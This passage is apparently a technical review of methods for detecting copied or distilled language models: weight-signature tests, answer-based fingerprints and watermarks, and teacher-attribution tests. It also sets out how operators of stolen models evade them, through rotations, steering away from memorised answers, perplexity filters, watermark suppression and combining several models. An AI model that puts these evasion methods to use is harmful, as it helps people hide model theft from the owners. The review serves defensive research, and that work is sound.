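disguised: 20 · (0.2, −0.1) − 0.1 · (10, 30) = (3, −5)

The order of the neurons does not affect a sum over them, and the scaling factors cancel in the product. Thakur and Khoury base their centred residual signatures on this product.

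*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) apply the same idea to attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token matters. Attention multiplies "query" weights by "key" weights, so a change to one can cancel a change to the other. Both methods calculate the product's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along each of its main directions. Reordering or rotating the rows and columns doesn't affect these values. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares patterns of activity instead.

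| Method | Disguises covered | Evidence | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred residual signatures | Reordering and rescaling, including both followed by fine-tuning | AUC of 1.0 in every trial | Rotation; models of different depth or width |
| GhostSpec (Wang and colleagues) | Reordering; rotation and scaling inside attention | Disguised Llama 2 scored 0.976, against a threshold of 0.85 | Changes to normalisation scales |
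| SELF | Reordering; paired changes to query and key weights | Proof that the measured values stay the same | Changes to normalisation scales |
| FNF | Reordering | Argument that the same neurons stay active together | Rotation; separately trained models from one family |

Centred residual signatures need one more step to remove a pattern that training gives all these models. Each block in a residual network adds a correction to the numbers passing through it, and after training, the product of a block's weights has unusually large values along its diagonal. Thakur and Khoury subtract the diagonal's average from each diagonal entry, compare the resulting matrices by cosine similarity, and average the similarities over the blocks. On small GPT-2 models, the subtraction reduced the similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

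Simpler measures sometimes failed badly in their trials. On small networks, the distance between models after matching their blocks had an AUC of 0 under strong rescaling, so every copy looked less related than every independent model. The cosine between raw weights fell to 0.80 under combined reordering and rescaling. The signatures stayed at 1.0 and took 5 milliseconds on the language models, compared with 388 milliseconds for Re-Basin.

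Among public models, two chat versions of Llama 2 scored above 0.99, while Code Llama, which was trained much further, scored 0.336. Seven independent models with the same architecture scored 0.0004 or less. The gap is wide, but Thakur and Khoury call a model related if it scores higher than every independent model, and with only seven of those, the smallest p-value their rule can give is 1/8. They also tried to train a small network to hide its ancestry. Lowering its score to that of an independent model raised its error by 1.5%, and pushing the score clearly lower raised the error by 12%. Many copiers would accept the 1.5% increase, if it holds for large models.

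GhostSpec has the broadest published trial of the three methods that rely on weight products. Wang and colleagues tested 55 pairs involving Llama 2 or Mistral 7B, including pruned, merged and expanded versions. Their main score reached an F1 of 0.987 (F1 accounts for both missed copies and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The disguised Llama 2 scored 0.976, the highest their formula can give, so the disguise had no measurable effect. When they used the singular values of the separate weight matrices instead of the products, a disguised model scored 0.259, well below the threshold.

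They chose the threshold to suit those 55 pairs, which inflates the result. But it also classified all 12 pairs correctly in a later trial on models of about 3 and 32 billion weights. Their second, quicker score nearly produced a false positive in that trial, when an unrelated model scored 0.6097 against a threshold of 0.61.

GhostSpec can also compare models with different numbers of layers. It searches for the best match between their layers and penalizes each layer it skips. A pruned Llama 2 with 24 layers instead of 32 scored 0.889, not far above the threshold.

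SELF adds eigenvalues, which measure how much a square matrix stretches the directions it doesn't turn. Its proofs cover any reordering of the numbers passed between layers, and any invertible change to the query weights that a matching change to the key weights cancels. Zhang and colleagues also use the fact that when fine-tuning changes a matrix, no singular value can shift by more than the size of that change. This helps explain why such methods survive light fine-tuning, but it guarantees little after heavy training.

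With FNF, the tester runs ten passages of text through both models and uses a technique from brain imaging to find, in each, 64 groups of neurons that tend to be active together. The score is the highest correlation in activity between any group in one model and any group in the other. Because FNF compares activity over the course of a text, the models can have different widths and architectures. Llama 2 scored 0.949 against its chat version, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.958 against its own.

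Those scores need careful controls, because the highest of 4,096 correlations can be large by chance. FNF might also wrongly flag a rival who happened to use similar data and methods. Liu and colleagues count it as a success that FNF finds Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion weights similar, but those models were trained separately and aren't copies.

### Rotations and normalisation scales

Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the numbers passed between layers would destroy the similarity they measure. They think this doesn't threaten their test on models such as Llama and Mistral, because the rotation would also change the models' answers. These models repeatedly bring the numbers to a standard size and then multiply each one by its own learned scale. A rotation mixes the numbers, so the learned scales would be applied to the wrong ones.

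Zhu and colleagues removed this obstacle by proving that the scales can be absorbed into neighbouring weights, after which a rotation leaves every answer the same. They used this disguise to defeat HuREF, an older method that also compares products of weights. On HuREF's three measures, ordinary copies of Llama 2 scored at least 0.98, unrelated models at most 0.13, and rotated copies between 0.03 and 0.16. Centred residual signatures should fail in the same way on the kind of model where they are most useful. The matching test still worked because it compares the values of hidden units, which stay the same when the weights undo the rotation.

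Rotating the weights doesn't change their singular values, but the disguise also lets the copier choose new normalisation scales, which stretch the weights unevenly. The proofs for GhostSpec and SELF don't account for this stretching. The tester can correct for it fairly simply by multiplying the learned scales back into the weights of both models before calculating the products. The copier can change the scales, but the weights combined with the scales must stay the same up to a rotation, or the model's answers would change. The singular values of the combined products should therefore stay the same under the whole disguise. The tester would need to set new thresholds, since including the scales could also change how similar fine-tuned copies and independent models appear.

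## Evading tests that see only the model's answers

All the methods in the previous section need the suspect model's weights or internal values. When the suspect model runs behind an API, the tester can only send questions and see the answers. The API's operator can refuse a question, reword it before it reaches the model, steer the model away from certain words, edit the finished answer, or use another model to answer.

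Answers contain less evidence than internal values even when nobody interferes. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, compared several methods on 149 versions of seven base models, with a limit of 200 queries per model. REEF, which compares internal values, had an AUC of 0.896. The best answers-only method was their own ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's answers shift when the tester swaps words in the question for near-synonyms. Its AUC was 0.720. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, REEF caught 63% of the related pairs and ZeroPrint 37%. (ZeroPrint's AUC was 0.913 in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, which used other models.)

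An operator can also fake a match. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes a provider who advertises a strong model but serves a weak one, fine-tuned to pass users' fingerprint checks for the strong model.

### Ten schemes and a hostile operator

In September 2025, Nasery and colleagues published the broadest study of what a hostile operator can do. The operator in their study has the model's weights and knows the published method, but doesn't know the owner's secret questions. Six of the ten schemes they attacked teach the model secret answers: Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, Perinucleus, Implicit Fingerprints, FPEdit and EditMF. Three others (ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint) rely on odd prompts. The tenth trains a watermark into the model's answers on one subject.

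Nasery and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with about 1 billion or 8 billion weights. They measured success as the share of secret questions that no longer identified the model. They measured utility as average accuracy on four benchmarks, relative to the same model before the attack. The benchmarks were IFEval (following instructions), GSM8K (school maths), GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and TriviaQA (short facts). They measured utility on models without fingerprints, so the figure excludes any harm from the fingerprint itself.

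*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) explains that owners choose improbable answers so that independent models won't give them by accident, and improbable questions so that customers won't trigger those answers. But improbable text is also easy for an operator to notice.

### Matching the answer word for word

A tester who asks a secret question needs a rule for deciding whether the answer matches. The prefix rule requires the suspect's answer to begin with the secret answer, the substring rule accepts it anywhere, and the keyword rule looks only for its most telling word. If the secret answer is "The capital of France is Paris" and the keyword is "Paris", the rules work like this:

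| Suspect's answer | Prefix | Substring | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Match | Match | Match |
| Good question! The capital of France is Paris. | No | Match | Match |
| Paris | No | No | Match |
| I am not sure. | No | No | No |

The prefix rule rarely matches by accident, but a small change of wording defeats it. A model that has memorised an answer is very likely to start with it, so an operator who steers the model away from its most likely opening will usually break the match. This worked every time on Instructional Fingerprinting. Even under the keyword rule, it defeated about half of the questions on Llama 3.2 1B and almost 70% on Qwen2.5 7B, partly because the owner had trained the model to answer similar-looking questions with an apology, to keep the fingerprint from appearing by accident. The apology became the model's second most likely answer.

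Under lenient rules, the operator has to interfere with more of the answer, because a model that can't open with "Paris" may still say "Paris" later in the sentence. This reduces the model's utility more, especially on TriviaQA, where the right answer is often only a word or two and the model's second choice is often wrong. Larger models lost less utility.

But lenient rules also make accidental matches more likely. One secret answer in the Perinucleus trials was just "Pl", the start of "Plum blossoms". A disguised copy that answered "Plunge into the sea" still matched under the substring rule, and so would an independent model that began with "Plants". One of Chain & Hash's secret answers was "Every". If a lenient rule gave an independent model a 5% chance of matching each question, Chain & Hash's ten-question test would wrongly flag almost 9% of independent models instead of less than 0.1%.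 A tester should therefore rerun the independent models under a relaxed rule before using it on a suspect.

### Too much confidence

Steering every answer away from the model's most likely wording also makes ordinary answers worse. Fingerprint training makes the model memorise the secret answer, which pushes that answer's probability close to 100%, whereas a model usually has several plausible ways to begin an ordinary answer. An operator can therefore interfere only when the model assigns one answer an unusually high probability. In Nasery and colleagues' trials, this recovered most of the lost utility. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from questions with one obvious answer, to which the model rightly assigns a high probability.

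Owners can't fix this simply by training the fingerprint less, because later fine-tuning can then erase it. Suppose the model has only two possible answers, and fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of the secret one, log(p/(1 − p)), by 2. A secret answer that starts at 99% falls to 93% and remains the more likely answer, while one that starts at an inconspicuous 60% falls to 17% and does not.

Nasery and colleagues think that Perinucleus fingerprints are more weakly memorised because their secret answers are unlikely but sensible replies to the question. In Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning trials, Perinucleus (which they call Scalable Fingerprinting) failed on all four datasets, doing worse than Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash. FPEdit edits selected weights directly, which leaves the model less sure of the secret answer. Evading it reduced utility by about 10%, roughly twice the loss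 for most of the other memorised schemes.

### Questions that no customer would ask

ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint find their prompts with a search that rewards only one thing, how strongly the prompt draws out the chosen answer. The results are jumbles of word fragments, sometimes from several alphabets. A language model can measure how strange a text is by its log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

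where n is the number of tokens. If a typical token has a probability of 1 in 10, the score is 2.3, and if it has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the score is 9.2. An operator can refuse to answer anything that scores too high.

The scoring model can be far weaker than the stolen one. Nasery and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B and even GPT-2, which dates from 2019. With the better scorer, they evaded all three schemes completely with almost no loss of utility. They also compared RoFL's prompts with real conversations from the WildChat collection and found almost no overlap in the scores, so few customers would notice the filter.

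Ordinary words can also reveal that a question is a test. In the version of Instructional Fingerprinting that Nasery and colleagues tested, the questions contain the phrase "THIS IS A FINGERPRINT MESSAGE". Fu and colleagues report that an older attack, which exploits such words, defeated Instructional Fingerprinting every time but had no effect on Chain & Hash or Implicit Fingerprints.

### Patterns that leak into ordinary answers

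The watermarked scheme has no secret answers to memorise. For each token, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens that could come next, and the owner trains the model to choose green ones slightly more often on one subject, such as health. The tester asks ordinary questions on that subject and counts. Leaving out a correction factor, the test is

z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n)

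where g is the green share of n tokens and γ is the share expected by chance. If γ is 50% and the suspect's answers are 52% green, one answer of 200 tokens gives a z of about 0.6, which means nothing. A hundred such answers give 5.7, a result that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests.

A watermark meant for one chosen subject also appears in the model's other writing. When Nasery and colleagues had a watermarked model write text from generic openings, about 35% of the passages showed the watermark at p < 0.01. An operator who has the weights can therefore compare the model's ordinary writing with another model's and work out which word pairs the watermark favours. By suppressing those pairs, Nasery and colleagues hid the watermark in 65% of answers, and the model lost 8% of its utility. The median p-value rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05.

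The harm to the model may be greater than the four benchmarks show, because suppressing word pairs affects all of its writing and the benchmarks mostly check short or easily scored answers. The 65% may also be an underestimate, because *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) presents a more effective way to learn a watermark's secret from watermarked text.

### What the evasion rates mean

| Scheme | Evasion rate in the summary | Rate and rule in the detailed results | Utility lost |
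|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 100%, keyword | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 95%, substring | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | 100%, substring | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | 100% | 100%, close overlap in wording | Under 10% |
| FPEdit | 100% | About 90%, substring | About 10% |
| EditMF | 94% | About 95% on Qwen and 70% on Llama, keyword in any of four answers | Almost none |
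| ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | 100% | 100%, because the operator refuses the question | Almost none |
| Domain-specific watermark | 65% | 65%, p < 0.01 for each answer | 8% |

Nasery and colleagues don't say which matching rule they used for each figure in their summary, and the rule seems to vary between figures. Chain & Hash reached 100% under the prefix rule. FPEdit's 100% presumably comes from the same rule, since only about 90% of its questions failed under the substring rule.

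EditMF's lower figure of 94% appears to come partly from a much more lenient test. EditMF teaches the model invented facts, such as the name of the hero of a novel that doesn't exist. The tester asks for the name in four wordings and counts a match if any answer contains it. With only one wording, evasion on the Qwen model was 100%. The 70% on Llama, however, suggests that the scheme is also harder to evade.

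These are also rates per question, and a verdict usually depends on several questions. EditMF's trials used 16 fingerprints. At 94% evasion, about one would survive, and at 70%, about five. An independent model would seldom guess even one invented name, so five would be strong evidence of copying. The evidence is less clear for Chain & Hash, where 95% evasion in a 128-question test leaves about six matches. If an independent model had a 1-in-256 chance of a match on each question, it would get six or more about once in 70,000 tests. But if the substring rule raised that chance to 5%, an independent model would ordinarily get about six.

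After the attack on the watermark, 35 of 100 answers still had p-values below 0.01. An independent model should produce about one, so a tester who looked at all 100 together would still call the suspect a copy, even though most of the answers would not show it individually. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that a tester can strengthen the evidence with more queries, and they consider the watermark more secure than the memorised schemes. They warn, however, that an operator might learn which subject triggers the watermark and block questions on it.

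### What if the operator has other good models?

The simplest evasion is to have another model rephrase every answer. Nasery and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the operator has no other model as good as the stolen one. But a weaker model may rephrase well enough, because rewording an answer is easier than working it out. Sun and colleagues had another model translate answers into French and back. This defeated Instructional Fingerprinting and Perinucleus on all three models they tried, and Chain & Hash on one. Their translator was probably stronger than the small models it was disguising, though, so the trial doesn't show how much a weaker translator would degrade the answers.

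Anyone can download capable models from several companies. The assumption that the operator of a stolen model has no comparable model is reasonable for a leaked leading model that no public model can match. It is much less reasonable for the case Gloaguen and colleagues describe, where a company publishes a model's weights under a licence that forbids commercial use and somebody sells access anyway. That operator can probably find other public models of similar quality, and could send suspicious questions to one of them while using the stolen model for everything else.

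In January 2026, Fu and colleagues showed two ways an operator can combine the outputs of several such models. In their setup, the operator has three models, each of which may carry a different owner's fingerprint. The first method works token by token and favours continuations to which more than one model assigns a high probability. Usually only the model that memorised a secret answer gives it a high probability, so this method filters the answer out. In the second method, each model writes a full answer, then votes for whichever of the others' answers is least surprising under its own probabilities.

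They tried this on six main models of 7 or 8 billion weights, each with two helpers of similar size and ten secret questions. These are the average evasion rates:

| Fingerprint | Combining tokens | Voting on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 98% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | 100% | 78% |

Voting worked worst against Implicit Fingerprints because their secret answers read like normal replies. It also worked less well when all three models carried the same kind of fingerprint. Pooling the models' suggestions without filtering out those made by only one model gave erratic results.

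On six benchmarks, combining tokens matched or beat the best of the three models. Voting usually improved on the main model, but couldn't beat the best one when the three were far apart in quality. Both methods need more computation, since every answer requires running three models. These results also weaken the argument that nobody with an equally good model would bother to steal another, because three similar models can perform better together than any one alone.

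Fu and colleagues tried combining models only against tests that use memorised answers. A watermark should be harder to filter out, because the green tokens it favours are mostly ordinary words that the other models would also suggest. Combining models would still weaken the watermark. If averaging over three models cut the excess of green tokens to a third, then by the formula for z, the tester would need nine times as much text to get the same result.

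### Fingerprints designed for a hostile operator

Nasery and colleagues recommend that test questions look like ordinary ones and that secret answers not stand out in the model's probabilities. They also say that verification shouldn't depend on the model repeating memorised text exactly, that fingerprints should be independent of one another, and that nobody should be able to discover them by prompting the model.

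The last two requirements are hard to satisfy together. A tester who doesn't rely on exact wording has to look for a feature that many answers share, and an operator with the model's weights can look for the same feature, which is why the watermark leaked.

Gloaguen and colleagues have since developed that scheme further by penalising changes to the model's behaviour outside the chosen subject and pooling the answers to as many as 1,000 questions. They report perfect detection in 25 ordinary deployment settings and under five targeted attacks. Their main trials used French, which gives a writer many choices of word. They warn that a subject that allows less choice needs more questions, which may explain why the scheme did worse when Sun and colleagues trained it on maths. In those tests, a different system prompt sometimes hid it on Llama 3.2 3B. Using a whole language also discourages blocking,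 because an operator who refuses French loses every French-speaking customer.

PROSE, Sun and colleagues' own scheme, follows the first and third recommendations closely. The tester asks ordinary maths or medical questions and checks only the meaning of the concluding sentence. Software turns that sentence into a graph of who or what does what, and replaces names and numbers with placeholders. For example, "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" have nearly the same graph. For each subject, the owner keeps four such patterns secret.

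PROSE identified the fingerprinted model in all 57 combinations of model and setting that Sun and colleagues tried, including those where they reworded the questions or translated the answers to French and back. It flagged none of the three original models. None of the 500 answers on other subjects contained the fingerprint's patterns.

Those trials used general-purpose rewriting, but an attacker who has learned the secret patterns could be a serious problem. On one model, 98 of 100 maths answers ended in one of the patterns, and anyone who has the weights can look for them by asking the model maths questions and comparing its endings with another model's. The published procedure has the operator check the last sentence, so an attacker who has read the method would also know where to look.

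*iSeal* considers thieves who share exposed test questions and can also edit the model's answers. A trusted authority uses a secret key to create a small scrambling network, which the owner keeps outside the model. The owner trains the model to unscramble text. To run the test, a judge scrambles a sentence, sends it to the suspect model, and measures how closely the answer resembles the original. There are 16³² (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible keys, and a key that differed from the correct one by a single digit never triggered the fingerprint.

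The answer also includes an error-correcting code. If the code lengthens a message from n symbols to N, the judge can recover the exact message if at most (N − n)/2 symbols are wrong. With n = 10 and N = 20, that allows five errors. The proof treats a deleted symbol as one error, but a deletion shifts everything after it and can make many symbols wrong at once. In practice, the fingerprint could still be detected after word deletion, paraphrasing, several other kinds of editing, and attempts to make the model unlearn exposed questions. Across 12 models, the paper reports 100% detection.

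The paper describes its tests with guessed keys as adaptive attacks. Those tests show that a stranger can't trigger the fingerprint, which helps against forged claims, but they don't show whether an operator can avoid it. iSeal's scrambled text isn't natural language, so it doesn't follow the first of Nasery and colleagues' recommendations. The paper's main experiments cover altered models and edited answers, but not the method that defeated RoFL, in which the operator refuses strange-looking inputs. The fingerprint also lowered Mistral 7B's score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, from 64% to 55%.

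*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* removes the matching problem by asking multiple-choice questions, so the tester only has to read a letter from A to D. The owner adds text to each question that pushes the owner's model from its normal answer to a chosen wrong one. A question qualifies only if its margin is large enough:

margin = min(L after, −L before)

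where L is the log-odds of the chosen letter, with and without the added text. A margin of 2 means that the letter had a probability of at most 12% before and has at least 88% after. As with DeepJudge's images, pushing too hard starts to fool independent models as well. Across four model families, the test had an average AUC of 0.986.

But the added text comes from the same kind of search that produces RoFL's gibberish, and the paper assumes that the service will answer the tester's prompts. The 0.986 figure therefore applies to an operator who doesn't filter questions. A tester could note that a service refuses test questions while answering everything else. Such refusals are weak evidence of copying, though, because an honest service might also refuse gibberish.

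*AdaptPrint* (2026) builds each new prompt from the suspect's earlier answers instead of using a fixed list of questions. For example, it may ask the suspect to continue one of those answers. It then checks whether the replies are consistent with the model it is looking for. An operator can't learn the questions in advance because they don't exist until the test begins. Its trials varied the system prompts, sampling settings and prompting strategies, which honest operators also change.

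Other designers have tested their methods only against fairly crude interference. KinGuard, the private-knowledge fingerprint by Xu and colleagues, still scored 100% after 10% of the characters in the test inputs were randomly deleted. Shao and colleagues reworded ZeroPrint's questions and added noise to the model's outputs, and the disguised copies still scored at least 0.86 for similarity to the originals. They didn't report how independent models scored under the same treatment, so those figures don't show whether the test could still tell copies from independent models.

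## Distilled copies

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a public mathematics model, and gained much of its skill by training on answers generated by a far larger model, DeepSeek-R1. A test that compares weights would classify it as derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and independent of DeepSeek-R1. The second result is correct by the test's definition, because the model contains none of DeepSeek-R1's weights.

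DeepSeek announced this parentage itself. When a copier does not disclose it, the teacher's owner has to look for traces of the teacher's text in the student's behaviour. Secret questions and answers are little help, because a copier who collects answers about mathematics has no reason to ask them, so the student never learns the secret answers. DeepJudge caught some extracted image classifiers by comparing their probabilities over a fixed list of labels, but a language model writes open-ended text.

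### What request logs show

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had identified over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 accounts, that were used to distil its Claude models. In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory on distillation. These findings come from the accusers, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind Anthropic's figures.

Providers look for distillation campaigns in request metadata, linked internet addresses and other signs of shared infrastructure, according to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Logs record the exact questions and answers, along with which accounts sent the questions and when, and nobody can recover any of that from a finished model. But the logs don't show what customers do with the answers, so a customer who sends a million questions might be training a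 rival model or running a busy product. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) points out that collectors also spread their requests over many accounts and resellers so that no single stream looks suspicious.

A test of the model can give evidence that someone trained it on the teacher's text, but it can't show who collected the text. People publish collections of model-written answers, and a developer can train on one without sending the teacher a question. To build a good case, an owner would therefore want both logs that tie the questions to an account and a test that ties the answers to the model.

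### Comparing a suspect with its earlier self

The obvious test is to measure how well the suspect model predicts some of the teacher's answers. The usual measure is log-perplexity, L, which is low when the model predicts the text well. But some teachers write text that every model predicts well, so a low L may be due more to the teacher's writing than to the suspect model's training.

Rawat and colleagues correct for this with an earlier version of the suspect, which they call the reference. It might be the public base model that the suspect's makers started from. The score for each candidate teacher is

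score = average over questions of (L of the reference − L of the suspect)

so it measures how much *better* the suspect has become at predicting that teacher. Here is an invented example with three candidates:

| Candidate teacher | L of the reference | L of the suspect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

B is the most likely teacher because the suspect improves on the reference most for B's text, where the probability of a typical token rises from about 25% to 37%. B's lead over the runner-up, called the margin, is 0.30. Ranking by raw likelihood would put A first, since the suspect predicts A's text best, but the reference already predicted that text nearly as well.

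To check the method, Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 students of their own. They started with four small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and trained each student on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B or GPT-OSS-120B). The questions came from either OpenMathInstruct-2 or s1. The researchers kept the 19 students that had improved on their base models and tested each one with questions from the collection it had not trained on. They also added a fourth candidate teacher, Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students.

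The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. Raw likelihood did so for only two, which is worse than guessing among four candidates. Raw likelihood failed for every student of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, presumably because those teachers write long passages of reasoning that are harder to predict than Llama's tidy answers. The evidence also appeared early in training. One base model had been trained on only 32 of each teacher's answers when the method first identified the teacher correctly.

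These students were easier to test than most real suspects in one respect, because the testers had the exact checkpoint from just before distillation. An outsider has to find a checkpoint to use as the reference. If the suspect's weights are public, a weight test can help by identifying the base model. For students of GPT-OSS built on the instruction-trained Llama 3.2 3B, the method still worked when the reference was the older, instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. It failed completely when the reference was a Llama model without instruction training, probably because the difference between the two kinds of training hid the difference between the teachers.

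### From the best candidate to a verdict

Picking the best match among four candidates doesn't show that any of them was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues use two significance tests, each for a different question.

The first test counts the questions on which a teacher chosen in advance gets the highest score. If the ranking were random, that teacher would score highest on about one question in four. The p-values for the 19 students ranged from 10⁻⁷¹ down to 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹, and the smallest is (1/4)²⁰⁰, the result when the teacher scores highest on all 200 questions. Because the comparison is with a random ranking, these p-values show that the preference is real but not what caused it. A model that nobody distilled might also consistently prefer one candidate, for instance because both learned from similar textbooks, and it too would get a tiny p-value.

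The second test is the one that could support an accusation. It asks whether the margin exceeds a threshold τ set from known cases:

t = (margin − τ) / (s / √N)

where s is the standard deviation of the margin from question to question and N is the number of questions. With a margin of 0.12, a τ of 0.067, an s of 0.2 and 200 questions, t is about 3.7, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000 trials if the true margin were only at the threshold. The testers multiply the p-value by the number of other candidates, because they picked the best one after seeing the scores. They also require a significant result on both collections of questions, naming the same teacher each time.

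This stricter test found fewer copies. When the testers set τ without using any student built on the same base model, the test detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, whose answers had left a fainter trace. When they removed the true teacher from the candidates, the test named none of the remaining candidates. When they instead set τ without using any students of the teacher in question, it named a wrong teacher in five of 19 cases. The strength of the trace depends mostly on the teacher, so a threshold learned from some teachers may be wrong for another.

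All of these false-positive trials used students distilled from teachers that were not among the remaining candidates. The trials don't directly measure how the procedure treats a model that learned from no teacher, which is what an accused developer will often claim to have. The procedure also did worse when another group tested it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, built 19 students from the same base models and teachers, and the procedure detected 11 of them and named a wrong teacher for three.

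Rawat and colleagues ran a more realistic trial on seven downloadable models. Six were DeepSeek's official distilled models, and other researchers had trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Among ten candidate teachers, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first for all seven models. When the threshold for each model was fitted to the other six, the detection test confirmed DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of six of the seven. It identified no other candidate as a teacher when DeepSeek-R1 was left out. However, the threshold from the controlled students gave the right answer in only 15 of 28 cases, about as often as a coin toss would.

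These results depended on seeing the teacher's reasoning. When the testers had only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Several companies hide their models' reasoning from customers, so an outside auditor may not be able to test whether one of those models was the teacher. The model's owner has the hidden text and can run the test, but a copier who never saw that text can't have trained on it.

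### Three models with disputed or unknown teachers

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose teachers outsiders have not established. One was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Its preview version from November 2024 provided a good reference. DeepSeek-R1, released between the two in January 2025, ranked first among the candidate teachers by a wide margin on both collections of questions. The timing is consistent with DeepSeek-R1 being the teacher, and this is the most persuasive of the three cases.

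DeepSeek-R1 is harder to judge. With an older DeepSeek model as the reference, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview both ranked near the top of the candidates. In a memo that Reuters reported in February 2026, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

The paper's second clue comes from unusual typographic characters, which OpenAI's o1 and o3 use more often than other models. The researchers had each model score o1's answers twice, once as written and once with those characters replaced by codes. A model that learned from o1 should score the coded version noticeably worse. The gap between the two scores was 0.057 to 0.073 for four student models that the researchers distilled from o1. It was at most 0.037 for nine models with no expected link to o1, though three of those gaps were still statistically significant.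 DeepSeek-R1's gap was 0.937.

The gap is weaker evidence than it seems because its size depends on the reference model. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the suspect, the gap was 0.32 with its smaller sibling as the reference and 0.83 with GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. DeepSeek-R1's reference was also an older and much weaker model, so part of its gap probably reflects everything else that had changed between the two. The main test on GPT-OSS had the same problem. With GPT-2 XL as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, but if both had learned from o1, the result might only mean that OpenAI's models resemble each other. The researchers call this part a preliminary exploration, and its results are too tentative to count as a finding against any of the three companies.

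### Working from answers alone

Reference-based detection needs the probability the suspect gives to each token of text it didn't write. Anyone can calculate this for a downloadable model, but many commercial services don't reveal it. Jang and colleagues therefore developed SCOUT, which needs only answers from the suspect and the candidate teachers.

SCOUT compares the grammar of answers, not their content. It labels each word by part of speech, then counts how often each sequence of three, four or five labels occurs. It averages these counts over many answers to build a profile of each candidate. SCOUT then drops the 15% of sequences that vary least between candidates and measures how far the suspect's answers are from each profile.

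Some candidates write in such an ordinary way that everyone seems close to them, so the raw distance can mislead. SCOUT corrects it with the distances between the candidates themselves:

Z = (suspect's distance − average distance of the other candidates) / their standard deviation

Suppose the suspect is at a distance of 0.30 from teacher A and 0.32 from teacher B. The other candidates average 0.28 from A and 0.40 from B, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Z is then +0.4 for A and −1.6 for B. The suspect is slightly closer to A than to B, but so are the other candidates on average, while its closeness to B is unusual. SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest Z, or gives no verdict if the runner-up's Z is too close.

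After Jang and colleagues removed the teacher, SCOUT detected 18 of their 19 mathematics students with no false accusations. It also detected 15 of the 19 students that had learned from ordinary conversations, again with no false accusations. SCOUT outperformed the reference-based method on both sets of students, even though it used less information.

The harder trial used 12 public models that people had made by further training two of DeepSeek's distilled models. SCOUT traced all 12 to DeepSeek-R1, whether the questions were about mathematics or everyday topics. It also correctly assigned the two base models from before the distillation to other candidates. The reference-based method matched these results on mathematics when it had the right reference. When the testers gave it the already distilled parent instead, it traced only three of the 12, because the comparison then showed only what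 had changed after the distillation. An auditor could easily make the same mistake.

Twelve correct identifications out of twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the descendants come from one teacher and two parents. SCOUT also had to pick a candidate in this trial, with no option to abstain. Its accuracy drops sharply when the candidates include close relatives of the teacher, which are the models an investigator would most want to tell apart.

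### Starting from the query logs

An owner who has already found suspicious accounts can use a more direct test. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) assume that the owner has logged the suspect's questions and the answers to them. They test whether the suspect model behaves more like a model trained on those answers or one trained without them.

To find out what each would look like, they train both kinds. In their trial the teacher was Qwen2.5 7B, and the suspects were versions of Llama 3.2 3B. They fine-tuned 50 copies of the Llama model on the teacher's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions. These are called shadow models. For each of 500 questions, the 100 shadows show how well a distilled model and an independent one usually predict the teacher's reasoning. The suspect's evidence on that question is

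evidence = log(probability of its result among distilled shadows ÷ probability among independent shadows)

and the test adds this up over all the questions.

Adding up scores over many questions let the test separate distilled suspects from independent ones. On a single question the two groups overlapped heavily, with an AUC of 0.67, which puts their averages only about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Over 500 unrelated questions that gap would grow to about 14 standard deviations, because the signal adds up faster than the noise. In the trial, the two groups' totals did not overlap, and the test caught every distilled suspect and cleared every independent one.

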